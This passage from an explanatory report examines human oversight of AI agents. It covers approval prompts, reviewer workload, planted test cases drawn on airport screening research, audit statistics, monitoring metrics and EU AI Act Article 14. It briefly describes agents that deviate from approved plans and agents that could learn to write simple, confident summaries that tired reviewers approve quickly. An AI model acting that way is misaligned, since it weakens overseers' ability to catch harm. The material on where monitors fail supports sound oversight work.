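One careless approval of a plan can authorise all 60 commands, and the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An approved plan is therefore safer if it sets limits that software can enforce, such as which folders the agent may change and whether it may delete anything. The limit "Delete merged branches on this machine only" would have settled whether the branch deletion was allowed. An automated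 check can compare each command with those limits and ask the user about any that would exceed them.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The reviewer can then see how the changes fit together and what the agent did, rather than what it intended to do. But the review comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

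### Defer no more than people can review

An operator can set the deferral threshold by first measuring how many cases reviewers can judge in an hour before their catch rate falls. It can then set the checker to defer somewhat fewer than that, because queues grow suddenly as the workload approaches capacity. A framework such as READY could use the measured success rate instead of an assumed one.

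Airports provide some of the best evidence on workload. European rules limit security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, after which they take a break or change tasks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes, and another group of 19 kept to about 20. The first group found a steady share of the test threats throughout a session when the workload was low or average, but when the workload was high, they sped up and missed more as the session went on.

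Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez that found a similar pattern. When screeners judged more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, by which point the share of targets they missed had more than doubled.

Both results suggest that a limit on pace matters as much as a limit on hours. But the four-month study measured workload in images per screener per minute and didn't assign it at random, so busy sessions may have differed in other ways. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired, and the first group's sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average. An X-ray image takes seconds to judge, while an agent's transcript can take 20 minutes, so AI companies would have to measure their own reviewers.

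If a checker limits its deferrals to what reviewers can handle, it must decide more cases alone when reviewers are scarce, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

### Planting tests among real cases

These calculations are of little use unless the operator knows what share of harmful cases its reviewers catch. The operator can seldom learn this from ordinary work, because harmful cases are rare and nobody knows about the ones reviewers miss. Airports deal with this problem by planting test threats for their screeners to find.

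In threat image projection, software adds recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats they find. In the European Union, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training. The planted images also let screeners see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

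Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), examined 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to compare people fairly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to luck. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long should have reliability

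r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

The airport's data fitted this formula well. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, and recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener. The number of images needed rose over the four years as average hit rates passed 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from very good ones.

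The researchers then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on the real items. Those whose planted hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. Planted tests can therefore show who is better, or whether a team is getting worse, but they probably overstate how much real harm people catch.

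Some planted images are too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After the researchers corrected for how they chose the sample, 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The share was 8% when the software placed the threat in a bag and 65% when it placed the threat among loose items in a tray.

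The effect on scores may be small. In a later experiment, screeners more easily spotted threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). The researchers estimated that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate doesn't cover implausible hiding places.

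Tests also achieve little if nobody uses the results. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that some airports had failed to submit required test data over fiscal years 2009 to 2014. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the screening, said they did not systematically look for national trends. According to GAO, the agency issued new data collection procedures in October 2016.

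An AI company could plant dangerous commands or doctored transcripts in the same way, as long as approving them did no damage. Anthropic's study of permission prompts planted one such command per tester. This measured the group's catch rate to within about two percentage points but revealed almost nothing about any individual tester's.

Testing individuals would be slow where people read few cases. If a team read 50 transcripts a week and 3% of them were planted, planting 100 would take over a year. Planting ten a week would shorten this to ten weeks but use a fifth of the team's reading time. A small safety team may do better to test its members as a group and accept a rough figure.

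The operator should also plant harmless cases that look suspicious. The system at the European airport recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who rejected every bag would have scored 100%.

### What random audits can establish

To estimate how much real harm the checker allows without deferring to a reviewer, the operator can have people examine a random sample of the actions it allowed on its own. Planted cases can't measure this because they test the reviewers.

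Suppose auditors read n actions and find no harm. If the true share of harmful actions is h, the chance of this result is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on h is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n for large samples. After 3,000 clean cases, the bound is about 0.1%.

The selective checker described earlier allows about 95,000 actions a day, so a harm rate of 0.1% would mean 95 harmful actions among them. The company's agents take only 20 harmful actions in total. The audit would have taken 50 hours, at a minute per action, without ruling out any plausible harm rate. To bring the bound down to one in a million, auditors would have to read three million actions without finding any harm, which would take 50,000 hours at the same pace.

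The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every harmful action. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 0.2% for 3,000 clean cases.

Random audits are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If a software update led the checker to allow a type of mistake that made up 1% of its allowed actions, 3,000 audits would turn up about 30 examples. For rarer harm, auditors can concentrate on actions that scored just below the threshold, but they may then miss harm that the checker scored very low. A small random sample of the remaining actions guards against missing a large amount of such harm. Research on supervising models that may be untrustworthy also treats human audits as a limited resource.

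### Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

A person who could recognise a dangerous action may still approve it because of boredom, pressure or lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the reviewer's job. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. At high-stakes moments, the software could prompt them to state what assumption their approval depends on.

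Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks and divide long-running work into shifts. They could also have people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so they keep the skill they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and to stop anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. A safety team can practically follow that last rule, but it is harder to apply to permission prompts, which usually go to the user who set the task.

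Another proposal is to watch reviewers for signs of fatigue, such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the data to judge performance. Reviewers could also learn to satisfy the measure. For example, if they must spend 30 seconds on each prompt, they can leave it open for that long without reading it.

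A reviewer's activity is a weak guide to the quality of their oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed hidden defects had often run tests and inspected the output, but had not produced the evidence that would have exposed them. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, measure whether the reviewer found the problem. If a reviewer misses planted errors, an employer could respond with a break, a change of task or more training.

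If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents could also learn to write confident, simple summaries that tired people approve quickly, which would make later reviews worse. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and argue that developers should check approvals against independent measures of oversight before treating approvals as a sign of success.

Their position paper draws on research into automation and human attention to argue for a set of remedies, but doesn't test them on people supervising agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight research in general as mostly conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

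Even the evidence for breaks is mixed. Buser and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which novices who screened simulated baggage for an hour did equally well under three break schedules. In an earlier study by Buser's team, professionals who worked for an hour without a break reported more distress than those who took breaks. Breaks may therefore be worth having for reviewers' sake even if they don't improve the catch rate.

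Extra questions and delays could also lead users to avoid the check. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. These interruptions are easier to justify for a few severe actions than for every command.

### What companies should report

If a company reports only how often its monitor flags planted attacks, outsiders can't tell whether any of these remedies work there. GovAI recommends that AI companies publish four more measurements of their offline monitoring and make the planted attacks realistic.

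Offline monitoring simplifies the miss-rate formula. It blocks nothing in advance, so every harmful case that the monitor doesn't defer gets through, as does every deferred case that nobody reviews. The miss rate becomes

M = 1 − drc

where d is the share of harmful cases that the monitor defers, r the share of those that reach a person, and c the reviewer's catch rate. A case counts as caught here even though the first harmful action has already happened.

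| GovAI's recommendation | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored in each type of deployment | A ceiling on d, if harm is equally common in unmonitored work |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | dr, for monitored work |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | c |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | How much damage a caught agent could do first, which M leaves out |
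| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Whether the measured dr and c apply to real attacks |

Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' work, 40% of synthetic attacks in the monitored work reach a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of those. Reviewers would escalate 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29%, of all attacks, so the miss rate would be about 71%.

Outsiders and the company also need the monitor's flagging rate, which Anthropic already publishes, to see where the other 60% of those attacks are lost. If the monitor flags 95% of attacks, later filters are discarding more than half of what it catches. If it flags only slightly more than 40%, the monitor itself is missing most of them. Detection time is only part of the delay, since an agent can keep working after someone starts reviewing its case.

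The airport studies show why the last recommendation matters. Screeners found real items less often than planted ones even after decades of work on the method. AI companies have far fewer real attacks to compare with their synthetic ones, so their published figures would probably be optimistic too. Reading synthetic attacks also takes reviewers' time away from real cases.

### What European law will require

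Under the EU's AI Act, developers must design AI systems classified as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

The people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

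- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control.

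Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under the amended timetable on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as biometrics and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they fall under EU product legislation. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Article 14 generally wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent unless someone used it for a high-risk purpose.

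Awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants missed most hidden defects despite a warning about the limits of the automatic checks. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard the Act's awareness requirement will be to enforce.

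*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more broadly that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. A regulator can more easily confirm that a stop button exists than that a tired person will press it in time. The EU's rules for baggage screening limit the length of each session and set a minimum score for detecting planted threats. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how many cases a person may have to judge and no minimum catch rate.
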